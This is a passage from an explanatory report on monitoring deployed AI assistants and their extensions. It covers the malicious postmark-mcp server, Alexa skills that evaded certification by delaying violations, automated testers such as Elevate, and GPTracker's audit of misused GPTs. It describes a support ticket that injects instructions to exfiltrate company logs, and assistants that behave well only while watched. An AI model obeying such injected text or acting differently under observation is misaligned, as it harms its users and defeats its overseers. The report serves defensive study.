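# Monitoring the security behaviour of deployed AI assistants: automated collection and manual audit

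## What is monitored, and who can see it

An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Alexa that answers requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, acts on them by sending emails, editing files or making bookings. Most assistants accept extensions made by outside developers. Alexa has skills, and ChatGPT has custom GPTs and plugins. AI agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks, can load "agent skills", packages of written instructions for a particular job. An assistant, its extensions and the store that distributes them make up an assistant ecosystem.

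Security behaviour is anything an assistant does that is relevant to security, such as leaking data, exceeding the permissions its user gave it, helping with a prohibited act or sending someone to a malicious site. Monitoring means collecting records of that behaviour after release and working out which show a real problem. Developers also test before release, but the results hold only for the version they tested, with the tools it had at the time.

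### Why behaviour changes after release

In September 2025, an impostor posing as the email company Postmark published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package let users send email through an AI assistant. According to Postmark, the impostor built up trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly sent blind copies of their emails to an outside server. Koi, the security company that found the theft, traced it to a single added line.

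Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate "for months", but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates this one's upload to 15 September and its malicious version to 17 September. Even so, anyone who had examined version 1.0.15 would have been right to approve it. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess based on 1,500 weekly downloads and the assumption that a fifth of them were in use.

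The "mcp" in the name stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, and a program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. Estimates of how often developers change these servers depend on what is counted. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of the changes. But Bharti compared registry entries, and a server's behaviour can change while its entry stays the same. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found more change. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

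Agent skills seem to be updated less often. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that developers mostly stopped updating software-engineering skills on ClawHub, a public registry, after the first release; 969 skills had a single version, though one had 72. When developers do edit skills, *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that many changes refine them or make them more complete, while security remains underdeveloped.

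Most extensions probably don't change in a given month, but it is hard to identify the ones that will. Bharti tested the obvious method of re-checking the 5% of servers with the most past changes, and it caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. Roughly half of all description changes were to new servers, which had no change history to rank.

The underlying model also changes, often under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May that altered its style and removed a writing and coding feature. OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in April 2025 began withdrawing the latest because the model had become too eager to please. The company acknowledged that it had not caught the problem before launch. The problem concerned the model's manner more than its security,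 but a security fault could also go unnoticed before launch.

Each new tool or permission also increases what a mistake can affect, even if the model itself doesn't change. Within a month, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced always-on agents with their own cloud computers, automations that start when something changes in a connected app, and access to iCloud mail and calendars. In November, OpenAI added a wallet that lets an agent pay for purchases once the user has approved them, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes.

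And users bring new tasks. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe a product manager who connects an assistant to email, a customer support system and the company's data warehouse, all for convenience. A customer then files a support ticket which asks the reader to collect the company's logs and upload them to a certain address. The assistant may treat this as part of the job. Nobody has edited anything, and no single connection looks alarming, yet a stranger's ticket now has a route to the company's data. (The three authors work at security vendors, so they have an interest in the problem, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that.)

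### Four observers

Who could have noticed the blind copies? It depends on where the observer stands.

An outside tester, such as a university group, types requests and records the replies. This is enough to catch an assistant that gives out malicious links, and the tester can repeat the same request every week and compare the replies. Since a model may answer the same request differently each time, one changed reply is weak evidence that the assistant has changed. The tester cannot see other people's conversations. With postmark-mcp, the replies would not have helped, because the email did go out and, as Koi points out, the assistant itself could not detect the extra recipient. Koi was also an outsider, but it could read the code, which npm makes public. An MCP server that runs on its developer's own machines does not give outsiders that access.

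A store operator sees what developers submit and what the listing shows. OpenAI says that submissions to the ChatGPT directory include connection details, testing guidelines, listing text and the countries where the app will be available. Reviewers also look at the labels on each tool, which indicate, for example, whether it only reads data or can change it. Missing labels account for 30% of rejections from Anthropic's directory, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*. After publication, Anthropic's dashboard for developers shows a week's calls and error rates for the 15 busiest tools. These figures would look normal for a tool that steals mail without producing errors.

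Store operators also vary in how closely they check edits. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains that changes to a published plugin's MCP server go live once they pass automated checks, while changes to its skills or listing data require a new upload. Anthropic does not ask developers to resubmit when they change a listed server's tools. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, describes what seems to be an older and stricter rule. OpenAI froze the list of tools at submission, but calls still went to the developer's live server, so a developer could have changed what a tool did without changing the list. The official MCP registry requires less than either store. Errico and colleagues note that it requires proof that the developer owns a code repository or a web domain, but not a code review.

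The model provider, the company that runs the model, can see far more than anyone else. It can record the user's messages, the model's replies and the data exchanged with tools. Anthropic, for example, collects all the data that goes into a tool call and the server's response. Many models write out reasoning before they act, and the provider may be able to read it. The provider can also record internal activations, the numbers a model computes to produce each word. The full record of one agent session, including messages, tool calls, results and any available reasoning, is called a trajectory.

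But the provider sees only the request sent to a tool and the result it returns. In the postmark-mcp case, these were a request to send an email and a report that it had been sent, and the theft happened between the two. Some business customers also have zero-data-retention agreements, which limit what the provider may keep.

The organisation that uses the assistant knows the least about the model, but here it was the best placed to check for the attack because it had the mail logs. Koi advised possible victims to search those logs for copies sent to the attacker's domain. Assistants now supply some records too. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) mention a by-user report that administrators of a company workspace can export. Errico and colleagues recommend going further and routing all tool calls through a gateway, a single checkpoint that applies the organisation's rules and keeps an audit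 record. They concede that an attack that resembles ordinary use may still go unnoticed in the logs.

### How the records are made and judged

The phrase "model-based" has two unrelated meanings in this field, which causes some confusion. In software testing, a behaviour model is a map of the states a program can be in and the inputs that lead from one state to another (in the simplest case, a finite-state machine). A tester uses the map to decide what to type next and to see which parts of a conversation remain unexplored. This doesn't require AI. In the newer meaning, an AI model holds the conversation with the assistant under test, reads records, or judges them. A tester can combine the two by having a language model draw the map.

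An AI judge is a language model that reads a record and gives a verdict or score on whether it shows a violation. Bharti operates a similar screen, in which a language model reads registry descriptions and issues advisory verdicts. Some verdicts were already wrong when the screen issued them because its copy of the registry was out of date, a problem that a better judge would not have fixed.

Static analysis inspects an extension's descriptions, settings or code without running it. It takes few resources and can cover a whole store, but it works best when the code determines what the program will do. Errico and colleagues argue that this is not true of agents, because nobody can predict which tools an agent will use or in what order. Dynamic analysis runs the assistant and records what happens. It can reveal behaviour that does not appear in any file, but only in the situations the tester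 tries.

Either method can produce a flag, which is an unconfirmed automated report that a record may show a violation. In a manual audit, by contrast, people choose what to inspect, read the evidence and reach the finding, sometimes with the help of software. Real cases often combine automated and manual work. For example, Koi's software picked out postmark-mcp after version 1.0.16 appeared, and Koi's researchers then read the code and established what it did.

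To say how good a flagging tool is takes two numbers, and it helps to have a third beside them. Suppose there are 100 records, of which 10 show real violations, and the tool flags 12:

| | Real violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 |

The base rate, the share of all records that really are violations, is 10 in 100, or 10%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 8 of 12, or about 67%. Recall, the share of real violations that the tool flags, is 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is easier to measure because someone only has to check the 12 flags. Measuring recall also requires searching the 88 unflagged records for missed violations, which is the work the tool was meant to save. If the base rate were much lower, most of the same tool's flags could be false alarms.

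### NIST's survey of the obstacles

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the obstacles to monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The survey draws on 87 papers and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal experts, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees. (These add up to 216, although the document gives a total of "over 250".) Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and shared documents. The literature search stopped in June 2025. The survey is best read as a catalogue of what practitioners find hard, since it does not measure how common each difficulty is.

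Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it is secure against attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

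Security behaviour falls under more than one of these categories. An assistant helping with a prohibited act is a case of misuse, but tracking breaches of a provider's terms of service comes under compliance. Attendees complained that many organisations do not track these breaches.

The document lists only one specific barrier under security, detecting deceptive behaviour. (NIST's *New Report*, the agency's web summary, classifies this as a gap in the methods instead.) A system that can tell when it is being watched may behave well only during that time. That would weaken outside testing and store review in particular, because the system can recognise a scripted check. The document lists the other security complaints among the problems common to all six categories. Attendees wanted a security monitoring standard that works across providers, and they were unsure where to report bad model behaviour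 as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability.

Fragmented logs fall under operational monitoring, but they matter at least as much for security. Attendees had difficulty logging systems that run across many machines, and one of the papers adds that with many agents, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at once. An investigator of a leak may find the user's request in one log, the tool call in another and the outgoing email in a third, with no common identifier to link them. Investigating across companies is harder because activity logs may contain personal data that the holder cannot legally share without consent, and because employers have no record of what staff do with an assistant through a personal account.

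More human reviewers would help, but attendees worried about the cost, and according to one of the papers, people may not keep up with live monitoring at scale. Attendees also asked how human annotation should work alongside AI judges and how monitoring differs from an audit. Rao and colleagues leave open how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring.

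## Alexa skills: testing guided by a map of the conversation

Skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, do jobs such as running a quiz or ordering a taxi. By 2020 Amazon's store listed more than 100,000 skills. Outsiders generally could not read a skill's code, so they had to talk to the skill to learn how it behaved. Between 2020 and 2024 researchers built several programs to hold these conversations, and the later ones used a behaviour model, or map, to guide the conversation. Their counts date from those years and do not describe the store in 2026.

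### Why one review was not enough

A skill's front end, which Amazon stores, lists the phrases the skill accepts and the kinds of information it can pick out of a user's speech, such as a first name (Amazon calls these "slots"). Its back end is the code that determines how the skill responds, and it runs on a server the developer controls. Before publication, a skill had to pass certification, a review against Amazon's policies. Reviewers could look at the front end and try the skill, but they couldn't read the back-end code. If the developer later changed only the back end, Amazon didn't review the skill again.

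Su, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *"Are You Home Alone?" "Yes"*, showed that the change could be as small as one question. Their approved test skill asked users whether they wanted to hear a joke. They then edited the back end so that it asked whether the user was home alone. The new question also took a yes or no answer, so the front end, on Amazon's side, did not change.

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) describe one limit on this trick in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*. A skill receives only the speech that fits its front end, so a developer who plans to collect addresses later needs a suitable slot at the time of review. The researchers submitted a children's skill that asked only for a first name but had a slot that also accepted streets and cities. After Amazon certified it, they changed the question and collected a full name in their own testing. The slot gave some evidence of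 the attack before it happened, and a careful reviewer could have questioned it.

Amazon could not solve this problem by reviewing skills again after each change, because it could not tell when a developer had edited code on an outside server. Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*, suggest that platforms could host all the code themselves. Even then, a skill could fetch new content from elsewhere. Hosting alone is also not enough, because Amazon already hosted some skills but locked their code only during review.

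Cheng and colleagues also tested how strictly Amazon reviewed skills. Over 15 months they submitted 234 Alexa skills, each designed to break one of 55 content and privacy policies. Amazon eventually certified all 234, including 193 on the first submission. For the 41 it initially rejected, the researchers added a counter to the back end that delayed the violation until, for example, the fifth session had ended. Of these, 38 passed on the second submission and the other three passed later.

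Google did better with actions, its equivalent of skills. It certified 148 of 381 (39%), including 44 of the 180 aimed at children, and the counter did not get the rest certified. A one-time review could therefore be much stricter than Amazon's was. Cheng and colleagues attributed most of the weakness to shallow testing, since reviewers usually tried fewer than three responses. Reviewers approved one children's skill even though its database showed that they had entered full names, which the skill was not allowed to collect.

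Voicebot's *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon* argued that the threat may be overblown, because Amazon also checks skills after publication, especially those for children, and many skills never find a user. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers removed the offending content for ethical reasons once a skill had passed, so we don't know how long it would have stayed up. Amazon told the researchers that it had added further certification checks.

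To see what was already in the store, Cheng and colleagues examined 755 children's skills that had either a privacy policy (a hint that they collected data) or a low rating. People talked to the skills, and a keyword detector then searched the responses. The researchers confirmed 31 of its 33 flags, a precision of 94%, but did not estimate recall.

### Programs that read listings and programs that talk

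*SkillVet* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, 2021) applied static analysis to 199,295 listings collected from 11 national Alexa stores in about two weeks of July 2020, which came to 112,029 skills after duplicates were removed. The software compared the personal data each skill had permission to request from the user's Amazon account with the data its privacy policy mentioned. About 43% of the skills that requested such permissions followed bad practices, such as leaving a permission partly or wholly unexplained.

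A smaller study, *Hey Alexa, Is This Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021), found that 23.3% of the policies it vetted did not disclose everything. The two figures may be closer than they look. Seymour and colleagues cite a breakdown in which 18% of skills that use personal data have an inadequate policy and another 25% have no readable policy. That is 43% in total, but among skills with a readable policy, the inadequate share is 18 out of 75, or 24%.

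Reading a skill's listing doesn't reveal every request for personal data, because the skill can skip the permission system and ask for a phone number aloud. A tester has to talk to the skill to catch this.

*SkillExplorer* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) automated this step, using grammar rules to identify the kind of question a skill had asked and what would count as an answer. It tested 28,904 Alexa skills and 1,897 Google actions. More than 1,000 skills asked for personal information without following the platform's rules for developers, and 68 continued listening to private conversations after the user had told them to stop, which their listings would not have revealed.

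Young, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *SkillDetective*, replaced part of the rulebook with software trained on examples. Their program sorted each response by comparing its grammatical pattern with examples that people had labelled, and then chose a reply to suit:

- For a yes/no question, it tried both answers.
- For an instruction such as "say your name", it extracted what the user should say.
- For a choice, it listed the options.
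- For an open question, it looked up the answer in an invented user profile.
- For a mixture of these, it used a small neural network trained on question-and-answer pairs, mostly from skill source code that developers had put on GitHub.

The program did not need to reply to plain statements. It also transcribed recorded audio and read text in images, and it once found a request for a name in an audio file from a children's skill.

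Young and colleagues tested 54,055 Alexa skills and 5,583 Google actions, and reported violations in 6,079 of the skills and 175 of the actions. Most violations were found outside conversations. Among the Alexa skills, 3,464 asked users for a positive rating, nearly always in the store description, and 1,709 health skills lacked a required medical disclaimer. Talking to skills revealed 1,362 violations, some of them serious and easy to find. For example, 34 children's skills asked for personal data, 19 of them in their first response.

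Google actions make up a small part of the sample because Google blocked automated logins. The researchers signed in through another website until Google blocked that route too. An outside tester's coverage therefore depended partly on how much automated access the platform tolerated. Seymour and colleagues note that such testing often breached the platforms' terms of service.

### The cost of starting again

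*SkillDetective* stored each conversation as a tree, with the skill's responses as nodes and the tester's answers as branches. It followed one branch to the end, then went back to the most recent answer it hadn't tried. This method, called depth-first search, works well when going back is easy, but a skill has no back button. To try "no" at the third question, the program had to start a new conversation and repeat its first two answers.

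The repetition grows quickly as conversations get longer. Suppose a conversation is three yes/no questions deep, and each answer leads to a different next question. It has eight routes, and walking each from the start takes 24 answers, although the tree contains only 14 distinct branches. At ten questions deep, it takes 10,240 answers to try 2,046 branches.

Young and colleagues tested skills at two speeds. The slower tests, used for children's and health skills, took about 14 and a half minutes per skill. The faster tests stopped seven nodes deep in the conversation map and took just over five minutes. At the average of about ten minutes per skill, testing all 54,055 Alexa skills one after another would take more than a year, so they ran several copies of the program at once.

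They defended the shortcut by arguing that most violations appear within the first few exchanges. This is probably true of careless developers, but the argument is weaker for developers who break the rules deliberately, because Cheng and colleagues got their rejected skills certified by delaying the violation.

### From a tree to a state machine

Seymour and colleagues describe a skill in which the user guesses the result of a coin flip, changes the guess as often as they like, and then confirms it. A tree of this conversation grows without limit, because each new guess adds a node. The same conversation can be represented by a finite-state machine with four states and five transitions, because changing the guess leads back to an existing state.

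A finite-state machine has five parts, (Q, Σ, δ, s₀, F):

- Q is the set of states. Each response from the skill corresponds to a state, such as "main menu".
- Σ is the set of inputs the tester can give.
- δ is the transition function, δ: Q × Σ → Q. It takes a state and an input and gives the next state, so δ(menu, "quiz") might be "first question".
- s₀ is the initial state, before the skill has responded.
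- F, a subset of Q, is the set of final states, where the conversation ends.

Vitas, a 2022 testing tool, applied this idea to voice apps. Outside testers don't have a skill's map in advance, so Vitas builds one during the conversation. It sends an input, uses simple language rules to turn the response into a state, records the transition, and lists inputs that might work next. It then picks one using weights that guide the search. It can choose an untried input from any state it is in, so it doesn't need to finish one branch and restart before trying another.

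Vitas's weakness is its simple language rules. *Model-Enhanced LLM-Driven VUI Testing of VPA Apps* (Li, Bu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing the voice interfaces of voice-assistant apps, gives two examples. Offered "Goodbye" and "Service Times", a tester that ignores meaning may choose "Goodbye" and end the conversation. If a skill words the same menu in two ways, Vitas records two states and tests the same options twice.

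### Elevate's three phases

Li and colleagues built Elevate to fix this. It uses a language model, GPT-4 in the main tests, to interpret the conversation, while ordinary software stores the map. This division matters because a language model can lose track of a long conversation, and one wrong entry in the map would cause errors in every step that follows. For each response, Elevate runs three phases, each followed by a rule-based check.

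In the first phase, state extraction, the language model receives the skill's latest response and the list of known states, and either matches the response to one of them or proposes a new state. A check then rejects any state that is neither on the list nor the response itself, and any match between states that accept different inputs. If the model proposes a new state, the check looks at which states the same previous move led to before and may suggest merging the new state with one of them.

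Next, the model generates inputs by listing short replies that fit the skill's response, guided by examples of the common question types. Without this guidance, language models tend to write long, polite answers that skills can't process. If a reply leaves the conversation in the same state or the skill can't interpret it, the check marks it as invalid and requests others.

In the exploration phase, Elevate gives the model the current state, the transitions already recorded from it, and the number of times the tester has used each input. The model discards inputs that led nowhere, then finds the most relevant one it hasn't tried, and then chooses an input. The choice fails the check if a valid input with fewer uses is available. When a check fails, Elevate prompts the model again and includes the reason. If the model keeps failing, which is rare, Elevate falls back on simple rules.

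Fox Tales, an invented children's skill, illustrates the phases together. It opens by offering a story or a quiz. It pauses during the story to ask whether to continue, and it starts the quiz by asking for the child's name.

| Turn | State before | Input | State after | Effect of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | "open Fox Tales" | MENU (new) | Accept the new state |
| 2 | MENU | "story" | STORY (new) | Accept the new state |
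| 3 | STORY | "no" | MENU | Accept the match: new wording, same options |
| 4 | MENU | "quiz" | NAME (new) | Overrule "story", which the tester has already used |
| 5 | NAME | "My name is Sam and I love foxes" | NAME | Mark the input as invalid: the skill did not understand |
| 6 | NAME | "Sam" | QUESTION (new) | Accept the new state |

After six turns the map has five states, counting START, and six transitions. F is still empty because the conversation hasn't ended, and the tester hasn't yet said "yes" in the story or answered the quiz question. Vitas would probably have recorded the reworded menu in turn 3 as a new state. It would then have had no record of using "story" in that state, and might have requested the story again.

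The skill in the table also asks for a child's name, even though Amazon did not allow children's skills to collect personal information. Elevate's map records this as one more state.

### What the coverage figures measure

State coverage is the share of a skill's states that a tester reaches. Li and colleagues first compared three testers on 50 skills, giving each the same number of exchanges. Elevate reached over 80% coverage within 20 exchanges. Vitas, an older tool that also uses a map, finished at 68%, and GPT-4 used as a plain chatbot without a map finished at 45%. The researchers also removed Elevate's guidance and checks from one phase at a time. Removing them from input generation mattered most, because skills often misunderstood the model's unguided replies.

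In a later test on 4,000 skills, Elevate reportedly achieved about 15% higher coverage than Vitas. This gain held for all types of skill according to the study's summary, but only for most categories according to its results section.

The coverage percentages can overstate how much of a skill was explored, because nobody knew how many states the skills really had. The researchers used the number of states found by at least one tester as the total. Suppose a skill has 20 states, and Elevate finds eight and Vitas finds six, with five in common. Together they find nine, so their reported coverage would be 89% and 67%, but their true coverage would be 40% and 30%. Elevate would still be ahead, but most of the skill would be unexplored. Elevate also did the merging that made Vitas's states comparable, so the measurement depended partly on one of the tools being compared.

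Young and colleagues had a firmer total. For 100 skills they mapped the conversations by hand, and *SkillDetective* reached 92% of the nodes on those maps. Their version of *SkillExplorer* reached 79%. (They had to rebuild that tool from its published description because its authors had not shared the code.)

To get their 4,000 skills, Li and colleagues dropped those without ratings and kept those whose behaviour seemed consistent. This makes for a fair comparison between testers, but it removes the skills that behave differently from one day to the next, which matter most for security monitoring.

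Higher coverage gives a tester more chances to find a violation, but it doesn't show that one exists, because a tool can also score very well on a skill with 50 harmless states. All four research questions in the Elevate study concern coverage and efficiency, not the number of violations the tool found.

The software can also reach a violation without recognising it. Young and colleagues tested this with 100 skills that the *SkillExplorer* team had identified as collecting personal data. When people checked them by hand, only 61 did. Some of the rest had probably left the store or changed, and the original finding may have been wrong for others. *SkillDetective*'s detector recognised 54 of the 61 from transcripts of conversations that people had held with them. When *SkillDetective* also had to hold the conversations itself, it found 50. Seven of its 11 misses therefore came from the detector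 alone, and better exploration would not have fixed them. The rebuilt *SkillExplorer*, which had lower coverage, found 41.

Part of the problem is that the detectors looked for particular words, so they could miss responses that a developer had rephrased. Later studies of other stores use an AI judge, which may handle new wording better. In this study, people still did much of the judging. Three researchers decided whether the responses flagged as toxic were toxic, and a manual check of the flags for health data found 12 false alarms, some caused by harmless tips such as "lower your blood pressure".

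Merging states saves time because two wordings of a menu usually do the same job, but it can hide a violation. If a developer changes "What's your name?" to "What's your full name?", an acceptable question may become a violation, and the map won't show the change if the tester merges the two. The record has to keep the original wording of each question so that someone can compare them.

Any map drawn from a few conversations will miss some behaviour. A skill can hide a violation until after the test with a counter like the one Cheng and colleagues used, and Seymour and colleagues warn that developers could design a skill to evade automated testing. As with postmark-mcp, testers also can't tell from the replies what the developer does with the data afterwards.

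Google shut down its conversational actions in 2023, and in February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa that uses large language models. A map with one next state for each state and input suits a scripted skill, but it works less well when a language model composes the responses, because the same input can then lead to several states. A tester would have to repeat each input and record how often each response follows.

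## The GPT Store: GPTracker's fortnightly collection

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT adapted to a particular job. A builder writes instructions in ordinary language and can upload reference documents ("knowledge files") and switch on tools. This requires no programming. Within about two months, builders had made more than three million GPTs. In January 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store to distribute them.

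Shen, Shen and colleagues monitored this store from the outside in *GPTRACKER*, a study presented at a security conference in 2025. Their program, GPTracker, collected the listings every two weeks. An AI judge then picked out suspicious GPTs for people to check. The researchers tested GPTs in conversation only at the end, when they tried 1,314 of them, fewer than one in 500.

### Collecting the listings

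The store had no complete public list, and its front page showed only about 200 GPTs. GPTracker therefore entered the 10,000 most common English words into the store's search box and saved the details of every GPT that came up. If a GPT from an earlier round was missing from the results, the program visited its page to check whether it still existed.

The first round, on 26 March 2024, collected 511,479 GPTs. By the sixteenth, on 23 October, the total was 755,297. (Shen and colleagues call this eight months, but the rounds span seven.) This total is hard to express as a share of the store because many of the three million GPTs were private. The first round probably missed some public ones. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found an unofficial directory with a claimed 798,000 GPTs in the same month, though some entries may have been out of date (*GPT Store Mining and Analysis*).

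Each listing included the GPT's name, description, creation date, last edit date and approximate number of user interactions. Many also had "conversation starters", opening questions that the builder suggests to new users. GPTracker could also read the full settings for external APIs, the connections through which a GPT uses another company's service.

But the field for the builder's instructions, known as the system prompt, was empty for everyone except the builder. A builder can change the instructions without changing the description, so an outside monitor faces much the same problem as with the back-end code of an Alexa skill.

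### Recording the messages behind a reply

To test GPTs in conversation, Shen and colleagues wrote a Chrome extension that opened a GPT's page, typed a prompt and recorded the data that passed between the browser and OpenAI. This data included the GPT's tool calls, which users do not see on the screen. Outside testers could therefore collect some records that normally only the provider has, but only for their own conversations.

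Shen and colleagues call each recorded message a "flow". It has a sender, a recipient, some content, an ID and the ID of its "parent", the message it follows. In their example, a user asks a GPT about the weather, which produces five flows:

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | all | Settings that start the GPT |
| 2 | user | all | A question about the weather |
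| 3 | assistant | weather.api | A request for weather data |
| 4 | weather.api | all | A temperature of 15°C, as structured data |
| 5 | assistant | all | The same temperature, in a sentence |

The researchers turn these into a graph by drawing one node for each sender or recipient and one arrow for each flow. The weather graph has five nodes (system, user, assistant, weather.api and "all", meaning the whole conversation) and five arrows, ordered by ID. The user sees only flows 2 and 5, so a tester who saved only the visible text would not know that the GPT had contacted an outside service. Unlike a behaviour model, a flow graph covers only what happened in one conversation.

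The researchers used the builders' own conversation starters as prompts, which produced 4,579 conversations and 28,464 flows from the 1,314 GPTs. Of these conversations, 3,366 (74%) used no tools, 1,160 used only OpenAI's built-in tools, such as web browsing, 49 used only an external API, and four used both. In one of those four, the researchers asked a GPT to rewrite an article so that it would get past AI detectors. The GPT opened a knowledge file and also contacted an advertising service, identified by name in the flows, for an advertisement to show the user.

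As in the postmark-mcp case, even this record ends at the outside company's server.

Shen and colleagues then used another AI judge to decide whether the GPTs had answered the prompts. In conversations without tools, the answer rate ranged from 46% for hate speech to 94% for high-risk government decisions. So some GPTs that advertised a prohibited service refused to provide it, at least when first asked.

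The researchers also conclude that GPTs using external APIs are more likely to answer. For illegal activity, the rate was 100% with an external API and 77% without tools. But the sample is small, with only 49 external API conversations across all categories. For economic harm, the rate was lower with an external API (64%) than without tools (77%), partly because some connections to outside services failed.

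### Choosing the judge's threshold

The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the AI judge to screen the listings. They gave it each GPT's name, description and conversation starters, and a table of 11 "forbidden scenarios", such as fraud, malware and privacy violation, that they had drawn from OpenAI's policies. They left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's rules on these had become unclear.

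For each scenario that seemed to apply, such as fraud, the judge gave the GPT a risk score from 0 to 1. The researchers ran the judge three times and averaged the scores for each scenario to even out random variation.

GPTracker also tested simpler software. One program grouped GPTs by topic, but it left about 249,000 of them ungrouped and handled slang and the store's many languages poorly. Another measured how close each listing was in meaning to each policy. It did no better than chance, partly because such a program rates "generate fake news" and "detect AI-generated fake news" as similar, although only the first describes misuse.

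The researchers then needed a threshold, the score at which a GPT would go to human review. They divided the scores from 0.5 to 1.0 into ten equal bands and picked 50 GPTs at random from each, except for the top band, which supplied nine. That made 459 GPTs. Two of the researchers labelled each one as misused or not, agreeing on 82% and settling the rest by discussion. With these labels they could calculate the precision and recall of different thresholds:

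| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| 0.60 | 0.604 | 0.939 | 0.736 |
| 0.70 | 0.741 | 0.831 | 0.784 |
| 0.80 | 0.774 | 0.532 | 0.631 |
| 0.90 | 0.814 | 0.208 | 0.331 |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. The researchers chose 0.70 because it gave the best F1 and accuracy.

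A lower threshold might have suited their purpose better. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but people were going to check every flag. A false alarm would take them some time to read, while a missed violation would stay in the store. In the labelled sample, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 would have raised the number of violations caught from 192 to 217, out of 231, and the number of false alarms from 67 to 142. Shen and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for anyone who wants higher recall.

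### Why the recall figure is conditional

The recall of 0.831 is the share of violations in the labelled sample that the judge flagged (192 of 231). It does not measure the share of all misused GPTs in the store that the judge caught, because the sample included only GPTs that the judge had scored at least 0.5. A misused GPT with a score of 0.3, for example, could not enter the sample and so could not count as a miss. For the same reason, recall is 1.000 at a threshold of 0.50, where the judge flags the entire sample.

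The equal-sized bands may also make the judge's recall look higher than it is. GPTs scoring between 0.50 and 0.70 made up 200 of the 459 in the sample, but they may be much more common in the store, where most GPTs are harmless. Suppose the store had 3,000 GPTs scoring 0.70 or more and 9,000 scoring between 0.50 and 0.70. In the labelled sample, 74% of the higher-scoring GPTs and 19.5% of the lower-scoring ones were violations. At those rates, the judge would catch about 2,220 violations and miss 1,755, a recall of only 56%, without counting any violations that scored below 0.50. The researchers could have corrected for this without labelling more GPTs by weighting each band by the number of GPTs in the store that fell into it.

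Shen and colleagues also read 120 randomly chosen GPTs that the judge had not flagged, and found no misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but 120 is a small sample of about 752,000. At 95% confidence, finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, or more than 18,000 misused GPTs. To show that the judge had missed no more misused GPTs than the 2,051 the study eventually confirmed, they would have needed to read about 1,100 and find no misuse, which would have been less work than checking the flags.

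They also searched the unflagged GPTs for the word "jailbreak", meaning an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, and found four violations. Three had scored 0.69 and the other 0.50. The judge therefore missed some violations, but a search for one word can't show how many.

### From 3,166 flags to 2,051 misused GPTs

The judge flagged 3,166 GPTs. Two of the researchers read the name, description and conversation starters of each, and counted a GPT as misused only if both thought it was. This left 2,051, or 65% of those flagged.

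The two reviewers agreed 85.66% of the time, and the rule excluded the flags they disagreed on, about one in seven. The judge's precision would be 65% if all the disputed flags were false alarms and 79% if they were all real violations. The 74% from the labelled sample falls between the two.

The researchers examined 120 of the disputed cases. In 40 of them, the GPT advertised an innocent purpose but could easily be misused. Another 38 GPTs had alarming names, such as "Poison Maker", but harmless conversation starters, and 37 bore the names of real or fictional criminals. The remaining five encouraged users to break the GPT's own restrictions. Reading these listings more carefully would probably not settle many of the disputes, because the reviewers disagreed about what the policy prohibits.

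Of 120 false alarms that the researchers examined, 63 showed no sign of misuse, 22 involved games or fiction, and nine gave too little information. The other 26 were GPTs meant to prevent misuse, such as scam detectors. Shen and colleagues had chosen a language model partly because it could tell these apart from GPTs that enable misuse, but it evidently did not always do so.

The largest categories among the 2,051 misused GPTs were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). Some of these labels sound worse than the GPTs they cover, since fraud includes academic cheating and economic harm includes gambling. The number of misused GPTs is also a poor measure of how much harm they did. One builder made 97 in four hours, all designed to get AI-written text past detectors. The most popular misused GPT served the same purpose and had about 300,000 interactions, roughly 40% of the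 total for all 2,051.

The confirmed cases make up 0.27% of the GPTs collected. In the earlier review by Su and colleagues, people found eight policy violations among 1,000 GPTs, or 0.8%. It would be wrong to conclude that misuse had fallen, or that people find three times as many violations as software does:

- Su and colleagues did not choose their 1,000 at random. They looked for GPTs with plenty of usage data and with features such as data analysis and file handling.
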